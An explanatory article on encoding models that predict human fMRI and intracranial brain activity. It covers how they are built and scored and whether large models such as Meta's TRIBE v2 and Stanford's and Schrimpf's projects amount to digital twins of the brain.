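# Human fMRI and intracranial encoding models as candidate digital twins of the human brain

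## How models that predict human brain activity work

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts a person's recorded brain activity from what they see, hear or read. Neuroscientists have built such models for about two decades, using photographs, films, music and spoken stories, mainly to find out which parts of the brain respond to which kinds of information. Since 2025, the developers of the largest models have presented them as digital twins of the human brain. A digital twin is meant to let a researcher run an experiment on the model and trust that a real brain would have responded the same way.

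How much trust that warrants depends on two fairly technical matters: what the recordings measure, and how researchers score a prediction.

### What the recordings measure

Most of the data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), in which a scanner takes an image of the person's brain every second or two. The scanner detects a side effect of neural activity in the blood, not the neurons' electrical signals. When neurons in a patch of the brain become more active, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels bring in more blood than the neurons need. The extra blood flushes out deoxygenated hemoglobin (the blood's oxygen carrier after it has given up its oxygen). Deoxygenated hemoglobin weakens the magnetic signal, so the signal rises as it is flushed out.

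The image consists of voxels, small cubes of brain that measure 1.8 millimeters on a side in one of the sharper datasets. A typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels, and each averages over tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers often transfer voxel data to a computer model of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The unit is then a vertex, a point on that surface. Others average neighboring voxels or vertices into larger regions called parcels. Averaging reduces noise, so the same model will usually score higher on parcels than on the voxels inside them. This makes a score hard to interpret without knowing which unit was used.

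The fMRI signal, known as BOLD, is less closely linked to neural activity than the textbook account suggests. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured blood flow and oxygen use separately from BOLD in 40 people. In regions where BOLD increased during a calculation task, it rose by 0.37%, while blood flow rose by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%, which is the expected pattern. But in about 40% of the voxels with significant BOLD changes, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction to BOLD. An encoding model trained on fMRI learns to predict BOLD, so its predictions will follow BOLD even where it differs from neural activity.

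The hemodynamic response, the rise and fall of blood oxygen after a burst of neural activity, is also slow. Neurons work in milliseconds, but this response takes about five seconds to peak. *Functional Neuroimaging in Traumatic Brain Injury* puts the peak nearer six seconds, followed by a dip below baseline at 10 to 15 seconds and a return to normal by about 20. Someone telling a story gets through a dozen words or more before the response to the first one peaks, so the scanner records many overlapping responses. The timing also differs between brain regions and even between neighboring voxels, with lags that vary by several seconds, according to *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing*. Early models of the signal led researchers to expect no responses faster than about 0.15 cycles per second, but *The temporal specificity of BOLD fMRI*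 cites experiments in which responses tracked stimuli at up to 0.75 cycles per second.

Intracranial recording measures the brain's electrical activity, millisecond by millisecond, rather than changes in the blood. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain, usually in patients with severe epilepsy who are awaiting an operation, to find out where the seizures start. Some of these patients agree to watch films or listen to stories while they wait. The electrodes may lie in a grid on the surface of the cortex (electrocorticography) or run along thin probes that reach deep structures. A standard contact still sums the activity of many neurons. Doctors choose the sites for medical reasons, so the electrodes cover only scattered parts of the brain, and the coverage differs from patient to patient. The modeling method needs little change from the one used for fMRI. *Feature-space selection with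 banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) lists electrocorticography among the techniques already used with encoding models.

### Building a model step by step

*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) is a tutorial on the basic method for fMRI. Its example data come from five people who watched short silent film clips in a scanner. Most of the clips are for training the model, and a separate set, which the experimenters showed repeatedly, is for testing it.

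A regression needs numbers as input, so the first step is to convert the stimulus into a list of numbers, called features, for each moment. In the tutorial, one set of features records which objects and actions are on screen, using labels that people assigned by hand to every two seconds of film. Another set measures how much movement there is in each part of the picture. Newer models mostly replace these hand-made features with a feature extractor, which is a pretrained AI model. The researcher runs an image, a soundtrack or a transcript through it and uses its internal activations as the features. For photographs, *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* (Gifford, Cichy and colleagues, 2026) used AlexNet, an early image classifier, and compressed its activations to 250 numbers per image. For speech, *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia*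 combines acoustic features with activations from two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and the language model BERT. AlexNet and BERT were not trained to predict brain activity, so in models of this type everything specific to the brain comes from the steps that follow.

The modeler next accounts for the slow blood response by making several copies of the features and shifting each copy later in time. With delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, the predicted response at second 30 of a film is a weighted combination of the features of what was on screen at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. Each feature gets its own weight at each delay in each voxel, so the model can fit a quick response in one voxel and a late one in its neighbor. In experiments with still images, researchers often instead summarize the size of the blood response to each picture as a single number, then predict that number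 from the picture's features.

Then comes the regression. Let *y* be the recorded activity of one voxel at *n* points in time, and let *X* be a table with *n* rows and one column for every combination of feature and delay. The model predicts that *y* is approximately *Xb*, where *b* is a list of weights, one per column. Ridge regression, the usual method, picks the weights that solve

b* = argmin over b of ‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

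The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The solution has a closed form:

b* = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The penalty is needed because the weights can far outnumber the training samples. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* describes a model for a film experiment with 1,705 features for scene content and 6,555 for motion, each at five delays, which makes 41,300 weights per voxel. For comparison, *Quantitative models reveal the organization of diverse cognitive functions in the brain* reports 3,336 training samples per voxel, from just under two hours of scanning. When weights outnumber samples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and most of them predict new data poorly. The penalty makes the solution unique and keeps the model from fitting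 noise. To choose the penalty's strength, λ, researchers fit the model on part of the training data with a range of values and keep the one that best predicts the rest.

Researchers repeat the fit for every voxel. The slowest part of the calculation depends only on *X*, which is the same for all voxels, so they can reuse its result.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues give a principled reason for using only a linear regression, even when the features come from deep neural networks. With a linear regression, the features have to contain the relevant information more or less explicitly. A flexible enough method could extract the content of a photograph from its pixels, where it is in some sense already present. Such a method might predict the activity of a face-responsive brain region from raw pixels, but it would be wrong to conclude that the region represents pixels.

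Even so, a model can predict activity in a brain area from features that the area does not represent. In the tutorial, the model built on object and action labels predicted activity in early visual and motion areas, which do not represent object categories. It could do this because certain things in films tend to move in certain ways, so the labels carried information about motion. When labels and motion features were fitted jointly, with a separate penalty for each set, the labels predicted only the category-selective regions, and the motion features predicted the rest. Without the motion features, the first result would have looked like evidence that early visual and motion areas represent meaning.

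Larger models often combine a core, which all the recorded voxels or neurons share, with a readout, which is the set of weights fitted to each one. In the recipe above, the core is a ready-made AI model and only the readout depends on brain data. Some groups train the core on brain data too. For *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (2025), Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues fitted an image network called GNet to all the voxels of a visual area at once, with a separate readout for each voxel.

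### Scoring a prediction

The test uses stimuli that played no part in the fitting. The commonest score, the encoding score, is the correlation between the recorded activity *y* and the predicted activity *ŷ* of a voxel, across all the time points or images in the test:

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √[ Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(ŷ − m)² ]

Here ȳ is the average of the recorded values and m is the average of the predicted ones. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Correlation ignores scale, so a prediction that rises and falls at the right moments but by half the right amount still scores 1. Some papers instead use R², which is 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)². It penalizes predictions of the wrong size, and it is negative when the model does worse than predicting ȳ every time. Another common measure is the squared correlation, usually reported as the share of variance explained.

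None of these can reach 1 in practice. If the same person sees the same picture twice, the two recordings differ, because the scanner is noisy, the head moves, and attention drifts. An ordinary encoding model gets the same input both times and makes the same prediction, so it cannot account for the difference.

The noise ceiling puts a number on this limit. Suppose that a voxel's response to a picture is a fixed signal plus random noise that changes on every showing. Call the spread (standard deviation) of the signal across pictures σ_signal and the spread of the noise σ_noise. Averaging the responses to *n* showings leaves the signal as it was and divides the variance of the noise by *n*. The share of the variance that a perfect model could explain is therefore

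ceiling = σ_signal² / (σ_signal² + σ_noise² / n)

Dividing the top and bottom by σ_noise², and writing s for the signal-to-noise ratio σ_signal / σ_noise, gives

ceiling = s² / (s² + 1/n)

To estimate s, researchers rescale each voxel's responses so that their total variance is 1. They then compute the variance of the responses across repeated showings of each picture and average it over all pictures to get the noise variance. Subtracting the noise variance from 1 gives the signal variance.

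Gifford and colleagues found values of s from about 0.75 to 2 across the visual cortex of eight people who looked at artificial images such as gratings, noise patterns and single words. For a single trial, the lower value gives 0.5625 / 1.5625, or 36% of the variance, and the higher gives 4 / 5, or 80%. Averaging three trials raises both percentages.

| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Ceiling, one trial | Ceiling, three trials averaged | Best possible correlation, one trial | Best possible correlation, three trials averaged |
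|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 36% | 63% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 80% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

When the same people looked at photographs of natural scenes, s ranged from about 0.5 to 1.25, which gives a single-trial ceiling of 20% to 60%.

A raw correlation therefore means little by itself. A model that correlates at 0.5 with single-trial responses explains 25% of their variance. That is 69% of the predictable variance in a voxel with a ceiling of 36%, but only 31% in a voxel with a ceiling of 80%. Averaging trials also raises the correlation, even if the model stays the same. In the noisier voxel, testing on averages of three trials raises it from 0.50 to about 0.66.

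Careful studies therefore divide a model's score by the ceiling. Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues correlated predictions with responses over 515 test images, each shown three times, set negative correlations to zero, squared the rest and divided the results by each voxel's ceiling. On average, their models explained 78% of the explainable variance in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 53% in V4, a few stages further on. They also left out voxels with s of 0.5 or less, which is reasonable because dividing by a tiny ceiling produces extreme values. The percentages therefore describe only the voxels with a clear signal.

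Researchers can estimate the ceiling this way only if they repeat the stimulus, which is easier with photographs than with a feature film. The "noise" in the formula also includes everything that fails to repeat, even if it is psychologically meaningful. If a scene makes someone think of their mother on the first viewing and of lunch on the second, the difference in brain activity counts as noise, and a model could reach the ceiling without predicting it. The eight people who viewed the artificial images did so under two different tasks, and in a preprint of that study Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) point out that their estimate counts real effects of the task as noise. As a related precaution, *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience* excludes from its ceilings any image to which the participant failed to respond on all three showings, in case attention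 had lapsed.

### What counts as a digital twin

The term "digital twin" gets loose use in neuroscience. The most careful attempt to pin it down in connection with AI safety is a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which separates four things that people tend to run together:

- A sensory digital twin models an animal's sensory systems at the level of representations. It predicts neural responses from stimuli, sometimes with extra inputs such as eye position or the animal's state.
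- An embodied digital twin models the entire animal: its senses, cognition and movement, its body, and its relationship to its environment. It could have a sensory twin inside it.
- A biophysically detailed model simulates the nervous system from the bottom up, possibly including realistic individual neurons and the connectome, the wiring diagram between them.
- A foundation model of the brain is a large AI model, usually trained without labels, that finds useful representations of neural data of any type, from single neurons to fMRI. It is a general approach, and modelers could use it in building any of the other three.

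A human fMRI encoding model most closely resembles the type of digital twin that the roadmap calls a sensory twin, because it maps stimuli to responses and is trained for predictive accuracy. The resemblance is loose, since sensory twins are "typically trained directly on single neuron response data", and the existing ones listed in the roadmap come from mice, rats, ferrets and macaques. An fMRI model predicts averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and the roadmap notes that a wide variety of models can account for such data equally well. Even a flawless sensory twin would fall well short of a twin of the brain in the everyday sense, because it would predict how the brain responds to input but not what the person then decides or does. The roadmap also treats a high accuracy score, which it extrapolates from scaling laws for single neurons, as a prerequisite for claiming a twin but "by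 no means the only metric that matters".

Mineault and colleagues are interested in digital twins because AI perception is brittle. A change to a photograph too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a chihuahua a microwave, and AI systems can fail badly in situations unlike their training data. Human and animal senses are far more robust. Mineault and colleagues argue that with an accurate model of a sensory system, researchers could run experiments that no living animal could sit through, find the source of this robustness and build it into AI. A model of human perception could also help an AI system anticipate how a person will perceive something, and so interpret instructions as the person meant them. They acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. In a toy simulation, they trained one network to imitate the internal activity of another, robust network that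 stood in for the brain. Under adversarial attack, the imitator reached 62% accuracy, compared with 45% for ordinary training and 68% for adversarial training, the standard defense, which requires no brain data. They call the path to human twins "more speculative" than the path to animal ones.

People who see human brain recordings as a serious resource for AI disagree about how to use them. Some want bigger models and many more hours of human data, as in TRIBE v2, Meta's model of fMRI responses to film, sound and language. Mineault and colleagues would rather start with animals, whose neurons researchers can record individually, and adapt the result to humans later. Others care less about perception and hope to use human recordings to teach AI systems something about human judgment. The strictest view is that predicting responses from inputs will never produce a digital twin, because a twin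 has to simulate how the brain works.

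## The case for scaling up human recordings

The best-known attempt to build a digital twin from human recordings comes from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. Its researchers think neuroscience has split into too many specialties. Separate groups study how the brain handles motion, faces and written words, each with its own experiments and models. This work has taught neuroscientists a great deal about particular brain areas, but the combined findings do not explain what happens in the brain when someone follows the plot of a film. FAIR wants to replace the separate models with a single one trained on a large pool of recordings.

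*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) describes three faults in earlier encoding models. Most were linear, so they predicted each brain response as a weighted sum of an AI model's activations. Researchers usually fitted a separate model to each person, so data from one person could not improve the predictions for another. And most models took only one kind of input, such as pictures or text, so they could not learn how the brain combines sight with sound.

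A year later, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, set four criteria for a model that could replace the specialized ones:

- Integration: it covers responses across the whole brain, in a very wide range of experimental conditions.
- Performance: it predicts at least as well as the methods that researchers have tailored to particular kinds of response.
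- Generalization: it makes useful predictions for new experimental conditions without further training, so that researchers can use it to plan studies.
- Interpretability: researchers can take it apart and learn how the brain organizes its functions.

FAIR's plan relies on large amounts of data and AI models that already represent images and language well, rather than on a theory of how the brain works. FAIR expects this approach to get further than theory has. Films help because they are full of jokes and misunderstandings between characters, which are hard to isolate in a simplified laboratory task. Accuracy was also still rising when the team ran out of recordings to add. D'Ascoli and colleagues compare the project to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. The comparison is generous, because biologists can measure a protein's structure precisely, whereas fMRI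 gives only an indirect view of neural activity.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also argue that prediction should come before interpretation, because scientific insights "are most legitimate if they derive from the model that makes the best ...". The film tutorial described earlier gives this some support, since adding motion features removed the false impression that early visual areas represent meaning. But researchers could see the mistake only because they knew what each feature stood for. TRIBE's features are the activations of large neural networks, so a higher score would not expose a similar confusion there.

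Some neuroscientists reject the premise. Karl Friston of University College London, in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine*, calls large generative models beautiful engineering that "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because understanding something means explaining it. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania told the same outlet that people keep mistaking prediction for understanding. FAIR's best reply is that a good predictor is useful even if Friston is right, because researchers can use it to identify which experiments are worth running.

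### From a film to a predicted scan

TRIBE, short for "trimodal brain encoder", takes as input the video a person watches, its soundtrack, and a transcript of the speech. Each input goes through its own frozen feature extractor, whose weights don't change during training on brain data.

The text extractor is Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. It processes each word with the 1,024 words before it, and each layer outputs 2,048 numbers for that word. Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, processes the soundtrack in 60-second chunks and outputs 1,024 numbers per layer. V-JEPA 2 processes 64 video frames from the preceding four seconds and outputs 1,280.

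TRIBE then aligns the three in time. Words arrive at irregular intervals, while the speech model produces 50 sets of activations a second, so TRIBE puts everything on a common grid of two time points per second. If several words fall within the same half second, it adds up their activations.

This design has two side effects. The speech model processes a whole chunk at once, so its features at a given moment carry information about sounds the listener has not yet heard. That does no harm if the aim is only to predict, but it would complicate any claim about what information the brain has at that moment. More seriously, TRIBE keeps the video data manageable by averaging V-JEPA 2's activations over the whole picture, which discards the position of things on the screen. Early visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field (retinotopy), and d'Ascoli and colleagues expected the averaging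 to hurt accuracy there. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original evaluation of TRIBE v2 did not test for retinotopy, tonotopy (the layout of auditory cortex by pitch), or the motion responses of area MT+.

TRIBE then compresses the features. It groups the layers of each extractor, averages within each group, and reduces the result to 1,024 values per input in the first version and 384 in TRIBE v2. TRIBE v2 then joins the values from its three inputs into a list of 1,152 numbers for every half second of film.

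A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes these lists in windows of 100 seconds. It has eight layers, and in each layer every time point can draw on every other time point in the window. The model can therefore relate a line of dialogue to something that happened a minute earlier, which a regression with a few seconds of delays cannot do. Neighboring time points are then pooled to give one list, *u(t)*, per second. The prediction for person *s* is

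ŷₛ(t) = Wₛ u(t)

where *Wₛ* is a table of weights that belongs to that person. The transformer is the core, shared by everyone, and *Wₛ* is the readout. With 1,152 inputs and 20,484 points on the cortex, each person's readout has about 23.6 million weights. Training minimizes the squared error between predicted and recorded activity. Unlike ridge regression, it has no penalty on large weights. Instead, training stops when the score on held-out stimuli no longer improves. To allow for the slow blood response, TRIBE v2 shifts the recordings by five seconds relative to the film.

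During training, TRIBE v2 also uses modality dropout, which blanks out each input with a probability of 30% but always leaves at least one. This keeps the model from relying too heavily on one input and lets it make predictions for a silent film or a podcast. Similarly, 10% of the time, the model replaces the person's own readout with a shared one, which is later used to predict the average response of people who weren't in the training data.

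### From 1,000 parcels to the whole brain

The first TRIBE, which won the 2025 Algonauts contest for predicting brain responses to films, predicted activity in 1,000 parcels covering the cortex. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at 20,484 vertices on the cortical surface and in 8,802 voxels in deeper structures, a total of 29,286 values, or about 29 times as many. These figures from the paper don't match Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), which advertises "a 70x resolution increase as compared to similar models", or The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds*, which gives the output as 70,000 voxels.

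The 8,802 voxels come from eight regions below the cortex: the hippocampus, amygdala, thalamus, caudate, putamen, pallidum, accumbens and lateral ventricles. The ventricles are an odd inclusion because they are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons. Yet in a passage on how the brain integrates the senses, d'Ascoli and colleagues list "parts of the ventricles" among the places where text and sound both contribute to the prediction. A predictable signal in fluid must come from something else, perhaps the surrounding tissue, or breathing and pulse that change with the film. The same sources could explain some of the accuracy in neighboring regions. Scores below the cortex are two to three times lower than those in the cortex.

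TRIBE v2 did address another false source of accuracy. fMRI signals drift slowly over a session, and a model with a long time window can learn to predict the drift. In two of the training datasets, this raised scores in brain areas that are otherwise hard to predict. Its developers therefore removed slow trends from the recordings, which lowered the scores significantly. The contest data for the first TRIBE had not gone through this step, which is one reason not to compare the two models' raw scores directly.

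### Whose brains the model learned from

The data table in the TRIBE v2 paper contradicts reports that the model was trained on more than 700 people. The Decoder reported that Meta had trained it on 720 people, and *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) describes TRIBE as trained on more than 700 individuals. The TRIBE v2 abstract mentions "over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects", and Meta's announcement refers to "more than 700 healthy volunteers".

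| Dataset | What people saw or heard | Use | People | fMRI hours | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | *Friends* and four films | Training | 4 | 268.7 | 67.2 |
| BoldMoments | Three-second clips with sound | Training | 10 | 61.9 | 6.2 |
| Lebel2023 | Spoken stories | Training | 8 | 85.8 | 10.7 |
| Wen2017 | Silent clips | Training | 3 | 35.2 | 11.7 |
| **Training total** | | | **25** | **451.6** | **18.1** |
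| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Full-length films | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | 1.9 |
| Le Petit Prince | A spoken story | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | 1.6 |
| Narratives | Spoken stories | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | 0.5 |
| Human Connectome Project | Film | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 |
| **Testing total** | | | **695** | **666.1** | **1.0** |
| **Total** | | | **720** | **1,117.7** | **1.6** |

The team trained the main model on data from 25 people, according to an appendix to the paper, and tested it on the other 695. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned the model on half of each test participant's data, which was at most an hour per person.

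TRIBE v2's training data is less varied than a count of 25 participants would suggest. Four of them supplied about 60% of the training hours, mostly by watching six seasons of *Friends*. They were also the only training participants who saw pictures and heard speech at the same time, so anything the model has learned about how the brain combines a speaker's face with their words came from those four people.

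D'Ascoli and colleagues deliberately trained the model on 25 people and tested it on 695 others. They cite earlier evidence that models learn better from many hours of recordings from a few people than from a little time with many, and they needed a large group to get a reliable average response for testing. News reports understate the model's performance in one respect, since predicting the responses of new people is harder than predicting those of people in its training data. But "scaling up" has so far meant recording more hours per person, and 25 volunteers cannot represent the range of human brains.

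### What the transformer and the extra inputs add

A new model can score well just because its features are better. To rule this out, d'Ascoli and colleagues built a linear model that uses features from the same three extractors as TRIBE v2 but replaces the transformer with a weighted sum over nine consecutive time points of the scan. They trained it for up to 30 passes through the data, twice as many as TRIBE v2, because it learned more slowly. TRIBE v2 still scored significantly higher on every dataset.

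That is good evidence for the transformer. The abstract describes a larger gain, "several-fold improvements in accuracy" over linear models, but the two- to four-fold gain reported in the paper comes from a different comparison, on new people with little data each. In that comparison, the linear model was trained from scratch on each person, while TRIBE v2 had already trained on 25 others. The linear model was also general-purpose, so beating it does not establish that TRIBE v2 matches the best specialized model of, say, early vision, which the performance criterion requires.

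The first TRIBE paper gives clearer numbers on how much the transformer and pooling data across people each contribute. The full model had an encoding score of 0.31 on held-out recordings from the four *Friends* viewers. Without the transformer, the score fell to 0.23, about three quarters of the full model's. Training a separate model for each person lowered it only to 0.29, so pooling, which is central to the idea of one model for everyone, added just 0.02. These four people had each spent dozens of hours in the scanner, enough for a model to learn a good deal from one brain. Pooling probably matters more when each person has contributed less data.

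The transformer also makes the result harder to interpret. Unlike a linear regression, it can compute information that is not explicit in the features, so its extra accuracy is not evidence that Llama or V-JEPA 2 represents a film the way the brain does.

To measure what each input adds, the team retrained the first TRIBE with some of them removed.

| Inputs | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.22 |
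| Sound only | 0.24 |
| Video only | 0.25 |
| Text and video | 0.30 |
| Text, sound and video | 0.31 |

Sound adds little once the model has text and video, probably because the transcript already covers most of the useful information in the soundtrack. The text-only version of the first TRIBE kept improving as the team gave Llama more preceding words, up to the maximum of 1,024, or several minutes of talk. D'Ascoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the model captures meaning well beyond the single sentence. That is plausible, but a long context also indicates roughly how far into an episode the viewer is, and the model could use that to predict slow drift in the fMRI signal.

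In TRIBE v2, combining inputs helped most around the junction of the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, toward the back of the brain. There the full model scored up to 50% higher than the best single-input model. Gains were smaller in the prefrontal cortex. In the first TRIBE, however, the video-only model predicted activity in the primary visual cortex better than the full model did.

D'Ascoli and colleagues interpret these gains as a map of where the brain integrates the senses. The location fits earlier research, but the gains do not prove integration, because each vertex averages over many neurons. If some of those neurons responded only to the speech and others only to the picture, a model with both inputs would predict the average better than a model with one, even if no neuron combined the two.

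Their evidence on interpretability comes from the shared readout, which stands in for an unfamiliar person. They used independent component analysis, which breaks a large table of numbers into statistically independent patterns, to extract five patterns from it. These resembled five known brain systems: primary auditory cortex, the language network, the motion area, the visual system and the default mode network, which is active during daydreaming and self-reflection. They checked this by comparing each pattern with maps from NeuroSynth, which combines the results of many published studies by keyword. Each pattern correlated strongly with a single map.

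This is reassuring, but it is a weak test of the model. Neuroscientists have found similar networks by applying the same method directly to recordings of people at rest. Activity in a network's regions tends to rise and fall together, so almost any model fitted to fMRI data should pick up some of the pattern. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies a more demanding test. It adjusts an input step by step to maximize the predicted response of a chosen region, and this recovered preferences neuroscientists already knew about. This test comes closer to what the fourth criterion requires because it connects a region to the kind of input that activates it.

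### What Meta means by a digital twin

Meta describes TRIBE v2 as a model that "acts as a digital twin of human neural activity". The company says the model will let researchers test theories without human subjects, and hopes it will lead to treatments for neurological disorders and better AI systems. Later in the same announcement, Meta says only that not every experiment will need human subjects. The research paper uses the phrase "digital model" instead. In an interview with IBM Think, the researchers King and d'Ascoli cautioned that any prediction for a new stimulus or person still needs to be confirmed by experiment.

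This digital twin models the brain's responses. Given a clip, it estimates what an fMRI scanner would record, by default for a typical viewer rather than a particular person.

D'Ascoli and colleagues call it a "fundamental limitation" that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and not as an agent that produces behavior. The first paper had already named memory and decisions as missing. TRIBE v2 also has no inputs for touch, smell or balance. It cannot capture the millisecond timing of neurons, and it represents a healthy adult brain at one point in life. Most of these gaps are in the data, and recording more hours of people lying still and watching television would make the predictions more accurate without filling them.

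A new project at Stanford aims to collect somewhat different data by combining high-resolution fMRI with magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of neural activity and can track it by the millisecond. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, with money from private donors. That is about 31 times the training hours of TRIBE v2, and an average of 140 hours per person.

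Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) plans ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental function to a single model. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, and also direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. These tasks would give a model some behavior to learn from, which TRIBE v2 lacks. According to The Transmitter, questions remain about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be to science.

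### Martin Schrimpf's program

Martin Schrimpf, who heads the NeuroAI Lab at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), also wants to build a digital twin of the brain. In TRIBE, AI models supply features to a component that learns from brain data, whereas Schrimpf treats the AI models themselves as candidate models of the brain. He describes the goal as networks whose internal processing matches the brain's representations and whose outputs match human behavior.

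Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand — and Control — the Brain* describes a research group that repeatedly tests people on vision or language tasks, compares their behavior and brain activity with those of AI models built for the same tasks, and uses the data to make the models more humanlike. The group's leader created Brain-Score, a public platform that began as his doctoral project. Researchers upload a model, and the platform compares it with brain recordings and human choices. Brain-Score now holds nearly a hundred datasets and has been used to test thousands of models.

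Schrimpf calls his philosophy "hardcore empiricism" in EPFL's *We're building an in-silico replica of the brain*. He would rather have a complicated model that works than a simple one that is easy to understand, and FAIR agrees. But Brain-Score also includes behavior, which makes it a stricter test in principle, because a model could predict activity in visual cortex quite well and still mistake a cat for a dog in cases where no person would.

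Schrimpf's most striking evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which he and his colleagues trained a model to write sentences that should raise or suppress activity in a reader's brain. When they scanned people reading the sentences, brain activity changed as the model had predicted. This is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary text, because a model that had only learned accidental regularities in its training data would probably fail on sentences designed to produce extreme responses. Schrimpf hopes to use the same approach to design a font that people with dyslexia find easier to read, or to improve treatments for depression.

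Schrimpf told Quanta Magazine that models of vision and language keep getting closer to the noise ceiling, and that he hopes a digital twin will take "only" a few decades. The models' progress supports that timeline less than it may seem to, because many different models fit averaged fMRI data about equally well, so a score near the ceiling does not identify the right one. Schrimpf also says that for decision-making and general memory, researchers are still far from being able to influence brain activity.

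His lab now also builds encoding models like TRIBE, and one of them bears on how much the case for scaling depends on brain data. TRIBE's developers argued that an encoding model should learn for itself how to combine sight, sound and text, because AI models that process all three might combine them differently from the brain. *MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, 2026) compared features extracted separately for each input with features from Qwen3-Omni, a single AI model that processes video, sound and text together, while keeping the brain side of the encoding model the same. The Qwen3-Omni features raised the score from 0.282 to 0.291 on a new season of *Friends* and from 0.174 to 0.195 on unfamiliar films.

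The evidence for this covers only one family of AI models and the same four *Friends* viewers. Still, the improvement required no extra scanning, so some future progress in predicting brain activity may come from better AI models rather than more recordings.

Gokce and colleagues also measured where in the brain their full model improved on a linear one with the same features. The correlation rose by about 0.13 in the visual network and 0.12 in a network that directs attention, but by only 0.04 in the limbic network, which is involved in emotion and memory.

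## The case for starting from animal neurons

TRIBE v2 was trained on fMRI recordings of blood responses in 25 people. Mineault and colleagues propose starting instead with individual neurons in mice and macaques, and adding human data only at the end. Researchers would record thousands of neurons while the animals look at pictures or films, then train a shared core on the recordings, with a separate readout for each neuron. They hope a good core will capture "a kind of average sensory system" that also works for unrecorded neurons, other animals and perhaps other species. They would then fine-tune a macaque core on noninvasive recordings from people to produce a human twin.

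Mineault and colleagues think this is more feasible than training on fMRI directly, since many different models predict a voxel's average equally well. Some simple algebra shows why the order matters. Say the core converts a picture *x* into features *z(x)*, and neuron *i* responds with *wᵢ · z(x)*, where *wᵢ* is that neuron's list of weights. If a voxel's signal is the average over *K* neurons, then

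v(x) = (1/K) Σ wᵢ · z(x) = w̄ · z(x)

where *w̄* is the average of the neurons' weights. A core that works for the neurons therefore works for the voxel too, and the modeler only has to fit one new set of weights. The reverse isn't true. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond to edges that are bright on the left, and the other half to edges that are bright on the right. The voxel responds equally to both, so a core trained on it has no reason to tell them apart. (Real voxels are messier, since the blood signal is not a simple average of neural activity.)

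Models are also easier to check in animals. In a closed-loop experiment, researchers use the model to design a picture that should strongly excite a certain neuron, then show it to the animal and measure the neuron's response. Researchers rarely record electrically from human visual cortex, although implants meant to restore sight may change that.

### How much recording a twin needs

The primary visual cortex, V1, is one of the best-understood areas of the brain. Even so, the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field once estimated that neuroscientists still did not know what 85% of it was doing. To find out how much data it would take to close the gap, Mineault and colleagues gathered results from ten studies that had built digital twins of visual areas in mice and macaques. They converted the scores to the fraction of explainable variance explained (FEVE), which is the share of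 the noise ceiling that a model reaches. In all three areas they looked at, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

FEVE = σ(a log t + c)

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* sets how steeply accuracy rises, and *c* shifts the curve toward shorter or longer times. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If *a* is 1, every doubling of the recording time doubles the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. Three doublings would take a model from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%, with each doubling adding less than the one before.

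This shape surprised Mineault and colleagues, who then found that ordinary linear regression produces it. With *N* observations, *M* weights to fit, and noise whose variance is *q* times that of the signal,

FEVE ≈ N / (N + Mq) = σ(log N − log M − log q)

For a neuron with 100 weights and noise as strong as the signal, 400 observations give 80% and 900 give 90%. The approximation requires more observations than weights, which is common in animal studies. One mouse dataset had thousands of observations and fewer than 100 readout weights per neuron. The fMRI film models described earlier can have tens of thousands of weights per voxel and only a few thousand samples, so the approximation does not apply to them.

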